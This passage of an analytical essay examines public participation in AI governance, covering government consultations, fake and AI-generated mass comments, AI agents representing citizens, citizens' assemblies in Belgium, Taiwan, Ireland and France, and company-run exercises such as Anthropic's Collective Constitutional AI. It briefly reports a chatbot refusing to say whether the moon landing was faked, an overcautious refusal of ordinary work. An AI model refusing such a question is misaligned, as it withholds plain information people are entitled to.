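The department said that the replies would inform the strategy, but almost any strategy could meet that commitment. Civil society groups complained that a month was too short and that the task force was too close to industry. Some of them opened a rival "People's Consultation on AI" with their own questions, though this gave them no control over the strategy.

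California offers a more useful model on a much smaller scale. The academics who advised Governor Newsom after his veto of SB 1047 published a draft in March 2025 and received just over 60 submissions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises that feedback and explains how the final version took it into account. Sixty submissions are easier to answer than 11,000, but a government that receives 11,000 could still list the main arguments and explain what it did about each.

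### The European code of practice

The drafting of the code of practice under the EU AI Act is hard to classify, because the European Commission's AI Office merely consulted some participants, while others came close to being co-authors. The Act itself gives them different roles, letting the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

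The AI Office began with an open consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote the text. They released drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and published the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

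Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access. They said other participants had little chance to speak in the working groups and could often only use an emoji to vote for questions.

The Commission answered that the chairs needed to hear directly from providers because providers would have to apply the code, and that every participant could read minutes of the workshops. The providers' role in applying the code is a good reason to ask them whether a test is practical, but a weaker reason to give them extra time to discuss which risks the code should cover, since the people exposed to those risks also know something about them.

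The third draft let companies choose whether to assess some risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act called this undemocratic. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, so the critics got part of what they wanted. It is difficult to tell how much of the text came from the workshops and how much from the chairs' judgement.

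Providers also had the advantage of being able to refuse to sign the code. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A code that no major developer signed would have been nearly useless, so the chairs had to take providers' objections more seriously than a charity's. The process was close to what Arnstein called partnership for the providers, but it was consultation for almost everyone else.

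### Ten thousand letters

Suppose a government asks whether AI companies should need a licence for every work they train on, and 10,000 people reply. Of these, 9,000 send the same letter in favour, written by a musicians' union. The other 1,000 write their own letters, 400 in favour and 600 against. Those 1,000 letters contain 40 distinct arguments, 15 for licensing and 25 against. The union's letter contains only one argument, which is one of those 15.

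| Method of counting | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter counts | 9,400 | 600 | 94% |
| The template counts once | 401 | 600 | 40% |
| Each distinct argument counts once | 15 | 25 | 38% |

The same replies show overwhelming support or a clear majority against, depending on a choice that most respondents will never hear about.

Counting letters measures how many people one side could mobilise, which is useful but isn't the share of the population that agrees. Counting a template letter once gives 9,000 musicians who believed what they signed only as much influence as one person who wrote her own letter. Counting arguments lets ten weak arguments, which a law firm can produce in an afternoon, outweigh a single good one that should count for more than all of them.

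*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests a sensible compromise, in which officials count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares but not as independent technical evidence, and disclose the weights they use. How much the number of letters should matter also depends on the question. Nine thousand identical letters add almost nothing to the first if officials want to know whether licensing would drive developers abroad. But if the question is whether it is fair to train on a song without paying the singer, officials can learn something from the letters about the values of 9,000 people, who are no less sincere for having copied the wording.

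Some mass comments are insincere. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality drew about 25 million comments by Spangher and colleagues' count, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that submitted millions of them, and a college student who opposed repeal had generated another 7.7 million with simple software.

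### Machines that write and read comments

Many of those fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warns that generative AI can produce huge numbers of submissions that look like the work of real people. In the licensing example, a language model could rewrite the union's letter in 9,000 different ways. Software looking for duplicates would find none, so the second method of counting would give the same 94 per cent as the first. Counting arguments instead of letters would be more reliable, because the 9,000 letters would still make the same point.

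Officials could require proof of identity, but this would discourage people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as employees who criticise their own industry.

Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts?* that language models could explain dense proposals to citizens and help them write effective comments. They also warn that experienced lobbyists may use the models better, which would widen the gap between lobbyists and ordinary citizens.

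At least seven American federal agencies report using AI to analyze public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. A good system could find the one comment in 10,000 that mentions a problem nobody else had noticed, but a bad one could file it under a general heading where nobody would see it. Officials can guard against this by publishing the comments and having people check a sample of those the system set aside.

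A government might go further and use a model to predict what the public would say. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 558 real proposals. Between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said, although the models copied the style of real comments much better. Only 5 per cent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of people's. Most models' comments agreed least with those of labour unions, even when the models were told to write as different kinds of commenter. An official who relied on such a simulation would have expected less opposition than there was, particularly from workers. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

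### Agents that speak for people

A more ambitious idea is to give each person an AI representative. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study conducted largely at Google DeepMind. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate "policy writer" agent drafts the resulting policy and revises it after each round.

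The researchers first had simulated people hold 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The simulated people agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to a task that forces conflict, in which the group divides a budget among four priorities.

Each person's influence was measured by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the percentage-point differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group decides on 25 per cent each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the score is 80.

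In 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people, an agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Instructing an agent to rely on logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. These results are a concern for a system meant to represent people equally, because someone who knows which instructions work, or can pay for a better model, would get more of what she wants.

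A sample of 746 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, gender, race and party, tried three processes for writing a policy with AI, in random order. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when their own agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from the most favourable of three measures. On the 10-point scale above, the agents closed only about half the gap. When participants took part in person, everyone else in the discussion was an AI. Participants split evenly when they compared being represented by an agent with a discussion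 among humans.

Satisfaction and a sense of fairness are forms of perceived legitimacy, but people can be satisfied with a process that changes nothing, and the budgets in this experiment were not binding. One participant said that her agent had been "steamrolled". Participants also changed their views slightly less when an agent spoke for them, so they may have missed some of what they would have learned by arguing for themselves.

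Agents might be most useful in discussions that the public cannot attend. A company could let them discuss confidential test results that it would never show to 746 members of the public. But the people represented could not check what their agents had seen or why they had conceded, and the company would be running the discussion. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify human participation rather than replace it, but a convener who is short of time may find it cheaper to use agents instead of people.

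### Consultation and the three tests

Consultation alone provides almost no accountability, because respondents can't question the convener or penalise it for ignoring them. Where conveners did have to explain themselves, another institution imposed the duty, such as a court reviewing an American agency's rule or the British Parliament demanding a report. A government that wants people to take its consultations seriously could accept such a duty in advance. Aaronson and Moreno cite figures showing that, on average across the rich countries of the OECD, only 32 per cent of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

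Consultation does best on transparency, though publishing the letters and explaining the decision are separate tasks. The White House published more than 10,000 letters but left outsiders to work out which requests the plan had met. Canada published a summary that outsiders could not fully check. Respondents most want to know what was done with their feedback, which the advisers in California explained.

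More replies don't make a consultation more representative, because the respondents still select themselves. A translator who has lost her work to AI may well respond, while someone who might benefit from a new drug in ten years probably won't. An organizer that wants to hear from both has to choose people at random instead of waiting for them to write.

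## Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly draws its members by lottery, or sortition, rather than by open invitation. Smaller versions are often called juries or panels. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. Governments, universities and campaigners have since held several on AI.

### From invitation to reply

Belgium convened a panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. It sent 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024), and picked 60 members by stratified lottery. In such a lottery, the organisers set a target for each group, such as women or people over 65, and draw names at random until they meet every target. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes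 how the organisers then phoned everyone they had drawn, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to members who lived far from Brussels. All 60 turned up, and only three dropped out later.

The panel met for three weekends. In the learning phase, members tried 15 applications of AI, in fields from health to defence, and put questions to experts. They then split into small groups with facilitators, whose job is to keep discussion on topic and stop confident speakers from dominating it. The groups worked out which uses of AI they wanted and which they feared. On the last weekend, different experts criticised the drafts. The members then voted separately on each of nine "key messages" for the final report.

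The last step is an official reply, in which the convener explains what it will do about each recommendation and why. Members of Belgium's assembly got only an assurance that their work would reach politicians. They wrote in the report that they now expected decision makers "to do their share of the work".

### Deliberative polls and focus groups

The political scientist James Fishkin, of Stanford University, invented the deliberative poll, which resembles an assembly but produces percentages showing what participants thought before and after deliberating, rather than a text they write together. The organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again with the same questions.

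The philosopher Bernard Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, thinks such polls are valuable but only interactive surveys, because participants cannot build proposals together, a task he considers much harder. People who answer a private questionnaire do feel less pressure to agree with the group, and their answers are easier to compare. But the organisers write every option, so a participant who wants something else cannot propose it.

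Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, people who answer an ordinary opinion poll are not briefed on the issue and do not discuss it with each other. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge a particular policy.

Focus groups are a market research method. A researcher gathers perhaps eight people, often from a target market, and watches how they react to a product or a slogan. The participants need not be representative of the public or learn anything about the subject, and the client owns the results. An AI company could use a focus group to decide how to announce a release, but not to find out whether an informed public would want that release.

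### The arithmetic of a lottery

If the members are a true random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error on a vote is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share voting yes and n is the number of members. For 100 members who split evenly, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points. The chance that the lottery selects no one from a group is (1 − g)^n, where g is the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, that is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent.

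| Members | Margin on an even split | Chance of missing a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 28 points | 54% |
| 60 (Belgium) | About 13 points | 5% |
| 100 | About 10 points | 0.6% |
| 447 (Taiwan) | About 5 points | Practically nil |

A vote of 70 to 30 among 100 people, like the one for a three-month delay in the release example, has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a public that had studied the question equally well would probably favour the delay too. A vote of 53 to 47 would be poor evidence of what that public would favour.

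The formula assumes that members' opinions are independent, but they no longer are after members have talked for several days. One persuasive member or one bad expert can sway the whole assembly, so two assemblies from the same population might differ by more than the margin of error implies. Dividing participants into many separate groups, as Taiwan did, at least shows how much the results vary.

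Even when members of a small minority are selected by lottery, they may be missing from many of the table discussions. An assembly of 100 would contain about five people from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. If the organisers spread them over ten tables, at least five tables will have none.

### Who says yes

People can decline an invitation to a citizens' assembly, and those who accept differ from the wider population. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population follows news about AI, and that 6 per cent of them accept, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. Of 10,000 people invited, 240 who follow AI news and 60 who don't would accept, so 80 per cent of the pool would follow AI news, twice the share in the population.

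Quotas for age, sex and region would not correct this if interest in AI is spread evenly across those groups. The organisers could add a quota for interest in AI, as Britain's climate assembly of 2020 did for concern about climate change. For an assembly of 100, they would then need all 60 of the uninterested volunteers. Even these 60 would be unusual, since they agreed to spend several weekends discussing a subject they don't care about. A quota can't correct for such differences between people who accept the invitation and people in the same category who ignore it.

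Belgium's assembly missed its education quotas, but by modest margins for a group of 60. About 47 per cent of members had some higher education, against a target of 41 per cent, and 17 per cent had left school by the end of lower secondary, against a target of 22 per cent. The organisers also aimed for 34 per cent of members to be between 16 and 24, far above that group's share of the population. There is a case for giving young people extra seats, because they will live with AI for longest, but the organisers made that decision themselves.

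### Assemblies on AI

AI companies have paid for some public deliberation on AI, but governments, universities and civil society have also convened it. Connected by Data, a campaign group, convened the People's Panel on AI, which brought about a dozen members of the British public to events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. The members asked for a global governing body for AI and for a British system that gives citizens a central role. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that they grew more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do, and that they compared their work to jury service. The panel had less authority than a jury, however, because a court has to act on a jury's verdict and the British government had not asked for the panel's recommendations.

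Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the country's panel and chose AI as the subject. Members had to say how AI should develop in Europe, name its risks and opportunities, and say what European politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for retraining, and wrote that monopolies in AI were not sustainable in the long run. The organisers had asked for a "vision" instead of recommendations because they feared technical advice would soon be out of date. This makes it almost impossible to judge whether policymakers followed the panel's views, since hardly any policy could be said to contradict a vision.

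Two smaller examples date from 2025. In Ireland, a citizens' jury on AI in health care asked for a regulator (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). A senior health service official, who also sat on the panel that oversaw the jury, welcomed its emphasis on keeping people at the heart of care, but this did not commit the government to a regulator. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center (2025) and the University of Geneva held an assembly over four full days. They described its members as being as diverse and representative as practical limits allowed.

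Assemblies of this kind are expensive. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) puts the cost at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and France spent more than €5 million on its climate convention. Expense may be one reason why calls for assemblies on AI outnumber the assemblies held. One such call, a University of Edinburgh report summarised in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, came out of a single day's discussion among people already interested in the subject.

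### Taiwan and the deepfake advertisements

Supporters of assemblies on AI most often cite Taiwan, where scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities in advertisements. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon to discuss false information and AI. They considered questions such as whether to strengthen the platforms' self-regulation or government supervision (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that AI only facilitated the discussion, and that a participant had to persuade the other nine people at the table before an idea could go further.

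The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* calls the event an assembly but says it followed Fishkin's model. The ministry sent 200,000 random text messages and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1 per cent. It matched participants to the population by sex, age and place of residence. Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider public, but 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of digital practitioners, some of whom the ministry planned to recruit through companies and social networks.

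Tang also says that the proposals became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent. The two-month figure fits the cabinet's approval of the bill rather than its passage into law. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported that the cabinet approved the bill, which would make platforms help to identify and remove fraudulent content, on 9 May, 47 days after the event. The legislature passed it in July, which is still fast for a law on AI.

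It is less clear that the assembly was responsible. The ministry had promised only to treat the participants' views as "important references", according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, and it later wrote that the event corresponded to a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. The survey results quoted on the Japanese wiki page *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* also don't show that deliberation won people over. After the discussion 85.5 per cent supported heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, 4.4 points fewer than before, so an ordinary poll would have shown slightly more support for the same law. The event may have helped in other ways, for instance by giving ministers the confidence to confront the platforms. But if scams did fall by 94 per cent, the law was mainly responsible.

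### Ireland and France

Ireland is the example usually cited to show that governments act on citizens' assemblies. In 2017, 64 per cent of its assembly on abortion voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in a referendum in May 2018 two-thirds of voters approved removing the constitutional ban. An earlier convention, a third of whose members were politicians, had helped bring about the referendum on same-sex marriage. In March 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

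French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. In February 2021, the members met again and graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

The subject matter explains some of the difference. Irish law requires a referendum to change the constitution, so the government had a definite next step and the assembly had a question that voters could answer with yes or no. The French proposals went to several ministries, each of which heard from lobbyists. A country that wants an assembly to influence AI policy would therefore do better to ask it whether a company should need a licence to automate AI research than to ask it for a vision of AI in 2030.

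### Who sets the frame

Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly lent support to existing EU policy. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion of acting on behalf of citizens while ignoring what they say. They point out that the panel's questions took the development of AI for granted. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind.

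They also worried about how the sessions were run. When a member asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel's use of it, a moderator cut in and moved on to someone else. The organisers also changed the mix of experts for the final weekend because they thought the members had become too critical of AI. This last observation is the most damaging, because it suggests that the organisers had a view of what the members should conclude.

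The organisers gave no introductory lecture on AI, because they thought any lecture would frame the debate, and they let members choose the themes. Petit and Oleart reply that the hands-on demonstrations framed it instead. Both may be right, since people cannot discuss AI without first learning something about it, and somebody has to decide what they learn.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the result. They write that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic part, but the members' report also contains a robot tax and an attack on monopolies. In a release carried by Press Club Brussels, the organisers acknowledged a gap between the EU AI Act and the members' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and the environment. A panel meant only to give its approval would not have produced such a gap. The objection to the question still holds, because members who wanted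 no further development of AI had no obvious place to say so.

Organisers could reduce these problems by letting critics and supporters each choose half of the experts, and by letting members call their own witnesses. Belgium's German-speaking community goes further by having a standing council of citizens, also chosen by lottery, pick the assembly's subjects, so politicians do not have sole control of the question. Den Dooven (2024) describes the community as the first to make a permanent citizens' assembly part of its decision-making.

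### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against letting assemblies decide for everyone else, however good their experts. Petit and Oleart quote her conclusion that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." An assembly is supposed to resemble the public and also to think harder than the public does. These aims conflict, because members who change their minds no longer resemble the people outside, who have not heard the experts. If the members do not change their minds, a poll would have been enough. Citizens who disagree with the result are left with what Lafont calls blind deference, since they have to accept it without having followed the reasoning or knowing whether the majority shared their values, and they can't vote the members out.

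The Belgian panel fits her description well. On a scale of one to five, its members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 over the three weekends, and their belief that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Other Belgians might have changed their views in the same way after the same weekends, but they did not attend them. A Belgian who still feared for her job would have found that the people chosen to resemble her no longer shared that fear.

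In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore defends the lottery as a form of democratic representation in its own right. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving, whereas elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected. On this view, deferring to an assembly is no stranger than deferring to a parliament, most of whose votes the public never follows. The comparison is partly fair, but voters choose members of parliament partly for their declared opinions and can remove those who abandon them, and a lottery offers neither safeguard.

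Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren (2012) suggest a more modest use, in which a voter without time to study a question treats the assembly's view as advice from people like herself who have no stake in the outcome. She can still check who the members were and who briefed them, and ignore the advice if she dislikes what she finds. Lafont accepts assemblies that start a public debate or challenge a government, but objects to assemblies that replace the debate.

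Ireland and the Canadian province of British Columbia avoided the problem by letting everyone vote afterwards. British Columbia's assembly designed a new voting system, which 57.7 per cent of voters supported in 2005, just short of the required 60 per cent. A referendum takes months to prepare, so it would suit a licensing law but not a decision to release a single model.

The public supports assemblies more than Lafont does. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, cites a 2021 survey of four European countries in which between 55 and 71 per cent of people thought governments should have to carry out an assembly's recommendations. The survey measures perceived legitimacy, and most respondents had probably never seen an assembly reach a decision they opposed.

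### AI in the room

Software could make assemblies cheaper and larger. Reber lists moderation, translation, summaries and help with writing as possible uses of language models, but considers this potential largely unrealised. The Belgian panel used OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise recorded discussions. Petit and Oleart call the test of AI transcription unsuccessful, while the organisers found that the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. They seem to disagree because the results depended on the microphones. A laptop in the middle of the table picked up too much noise for some discussions to be transcribed, but individual microphones worked well.

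A more ambitious system, the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group might accept, collects criticism and revises them. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), a paper by its developers, reports that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The margin is small, but a machine can serve thousands of groups at once.

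As an online discussion grows, its software has more influence over whose ideas are heard. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes online deliberation platforms as a loop in which participants submit ideas, give their opinions on them, and see a summary that prompts new ones. Nobody can read thousands of proposals, so an algorithm selects which ones each person sees and which appear in the summary. Grossi finds that researchers have hardly studied which algorithms to use.

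The method of choosing which ideas to include in a summary can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of participants approve of one set of five ideas and the other 40 per cent approve of a different five. If the summary includes the five ideas with the most approvals, all of them come from the majority's set. If it includes ideas in proportion to their support, three come from the majority's set and two from the minority's. Both summaries are accurate, but participants who see the first may never learn that a large minority disagrees.

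### Whether losers accept the result

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could increase it in an experiment with 181 online workers. Some gave a 45-minute interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some explored a chart that placed other people by their predicted support for a policy on the minimum wage or hiring, and could hear recorded excerpts of those people describing their experiences. Every participant then saw decisions that went against their stated preference.

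Those who had used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people better. They were not consistently more curious about others or more willing to talk to them, in part because the chart sometimes made divisions more visible. The results are encouraging, but the participants had little to lose. Learning about a stranger's life may be less consoling to someone whose job depends on the decision.

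One of the Belgian panel's members abstained on the message about keeping humans involved in AI decisions, even though he agreed with it, because he felt he had had very little chance to join the debate. This is a small piece of evidence, but if people on the winning side can reject a result because of how the group reached it, a fair process must matter even more to those who lose. The panel barely changed members' trust in institutions, although a vice-president of the European Commission hoped it had made citizens trust politicians more. Average trust in the federal government rose by 0.1 points out of 5, and trust in EU institutions fell by the same amount.

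### A council that chooses constitutions

Most citizens' assemblies can only make recommendations, but *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes one with the power to make decisions, called the People's AI Constitution Council. It would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lottery to represent the country, who would receive a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. To be eligible for certain federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three.

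The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the submissions and help prepare the briefing, but the council would make the choices. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

Frazier's mechanism is clever because a government may set conditions on what it buys, so the council would have power without a law telling companies how to train their models. Its choices would be binding within its remit, which is level 3 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, and the fixed terms bring it close to level 4. Having three constitutions instead of a single official text also leaves room for disagreement about values.

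The council's remit is narrow, though. A constitution governs how a model behaves, so the council could not slow development or stop a company from automating its research. It might also be choosing among texts that the companies wrote. If it picked Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's, the public would have endorsed the existing arrangement without changing it. A company could also train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else, which Frazier allows. He expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the federal standard, but they might not.

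Framing would be a problem here too, because AI experts in government and industry would write the training material and CAISI would vet it. CAISI belongs to an administration with its own views about which values AI should have, and it would be hard to tell whether CAISI had slanted its analysis to suit them. Members would also have to serve for two years. Unless the government paid them well and protected their jobs, the people who accepted would be even less typical than those who give up three weekends. American courts might also object, because the Constitution specifies how people who exercise significant federal authority are appointed, and it does not provide for a lottery. An official could avoid this problem by formally adopting the council's choices, but would then be free to reject them.

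The council would be worth trying as a way to set values for the models that government uses, though it would not give the public control of AI.

### An assembly that asks for a halt

Suppose a government asks 100 people chosen by lottery how it should treat companies that use AI to build better AI. After five weekends, 72 of them vote to halt this work until outside evaluators can show that people still control it. Ministers thank the members but take no action, and the companies continue the work.

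The ministers' refusal may still be democratic. Voters elected them and did not elect the 100, and they may have good reasons. If they promised only to consider the result, they have kept their promise. But the vote is evidence they cannot easily dismiss. If the lottery worked well, between 63 and 81 per cent of an equally informed public would probably agree with the halt, so ministers can no longer say that people want one only because they don't understand AI.

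The refusal looks worse if the ministers later cite the assembly as proof that they listen, and worse still if they would have followed a vote for faster development. A government that carries out only the recommendations it already liked has given the assembly no power, however many it accepts. The best measure of uptake is therefore how the convener treats the recommendations it disliked.

Delaying a response to an assembly's recommendation can have the same effect as rejecting it. A careful reply after six months would be respectable for most subjects, but by then a company may have trained its next model. A legislature could address this by passing a standstill rule before the assembly meets, barring companies from taking the disputed step until elected representatives have debated the recommendation and voted on it. The final decision would stay with people whom voters can remove, and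 they would have to make it in public before companies could act.

### Judged by the three tests

An assembly's members never face re-election and disband after finishing their report. This protects them from donors, but it also leaves no forum that can question them if their advice turns out badly. The convener is accountable only where a rule obliges it to respond. The French members graded their government's response 3.3 out of 10, but the grade had no formal consequences.

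Transparency depends on the organisers. Belgium published its quotas, members' reasons for abstaining and their changes of opinion, which is more than most companies or ministries disclose about how they reach their views. But it was two outside observers who reported that the organisers had changed the mix of experts. Small groups usually meet in private so that people can change their minds without embarrassment. There is a good case for keeping these meetings private, but none for hiding who chose the witnesses or who pays them.

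Assemblies do best on representation, at least in the sense that their members resemble the population. A good lottery brings together people who have lost work to AI, people who hope it will cure them, and people who have never thought about it, whom consultations rarely attract. But the lottery can draw only from the population that the organisers chose. Belgium invited people in Belgium, so a translator in Lisbon could not be selected. Including her would require the kind of global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose.

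## Public input organised by companies

AI companies can consult people in dozens of countries without asking any government's permission, and several have done so in recent years. Some of these exercises resemble citizens' assemblies and others are closer to opinion polls, but in each case the company kept the final decision.

Public input organised by companies lets people contribute to a decision without transferring power to them. The company keeps the right to choose the question, interpret the answers and reject them. Participants may still have influence, because a company can adopt a suggestion simply because it is good. The difference between influence and power would become clear if participants wanted something that the company did not.

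### How much of a decision changes hands

The Democracy Levels, a scale by Ovadya and colleagues, divides a decision into five roles. Each level above zero hands over one more of them. Their running example is a company that needs rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | Role handed over | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informing the decision | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
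| 2 | Specifying the decision | Participants produce finished rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Making it binding | The company must apply the rules unless an agreed process finds them unworkable |
| 4 | Starting the process | A new round begins automatically when a set condition is met, such as a new model being ready to deploy |
| 5 | Governing the process | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such rounds take place |

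The step from level 1 to level 2 matters because a company can leave out parts of a vague recommendation without anyone noticing, but it has to object openly if it wants to change a finished rule.

The levels measure how much power a process has, but not whether it should have that power. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess factors such as whether participants were representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public accepts the process.

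Meta's case shows why both assessments are needed. Its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at level 4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform its policies and products, which is level 1. The Oversight Board does show that a technology company can choose to bind itself.

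### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic employees had put together the constitution that Claude relied on at the time. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain how they produced an alternative.

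A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had problems with its data. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own, but do not discuss them. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement.

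The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They cut one that asked the AI to report illegal activity, because changing a model's constitution would not enable it to do so. They would presumably have cut a statement asking Anthropic to build less powerful models for the same reason.

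To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included in the constitution, which it would reach if roughly 85 per cent of each group agreed. If 95 per cent of a large group and 60 per cent of a small one agreed, the score would be 0.57 and the statement would fail, even if the large group contained four-fifths of the participants and 88 per cent of all participants agreed. This rule protects a minority from the majority, but it also leaves out most of what Americans disagree about, which is where a company most needs to know whose view to follow.

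The researchers chose the cut-off to match Anthropic's constitution, mainly to make the training more likely to work. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

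The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on the other constitution on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did as well at mathematics and language. It also explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

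Although the public helped shape the model, its answers to survey questions were slightly less like those of every American political group, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, in keeping with the participants' wish for impartiality.

The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution, and most of them worked for Anthropic or its partner. Still, they published the data, and the exercise produced rules for training a chatbot, as participants had been told it would. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company adopted one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, for the Claude 3 models, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution written mainly by its own staff.

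### OpenAI, from grants to the Model Spec

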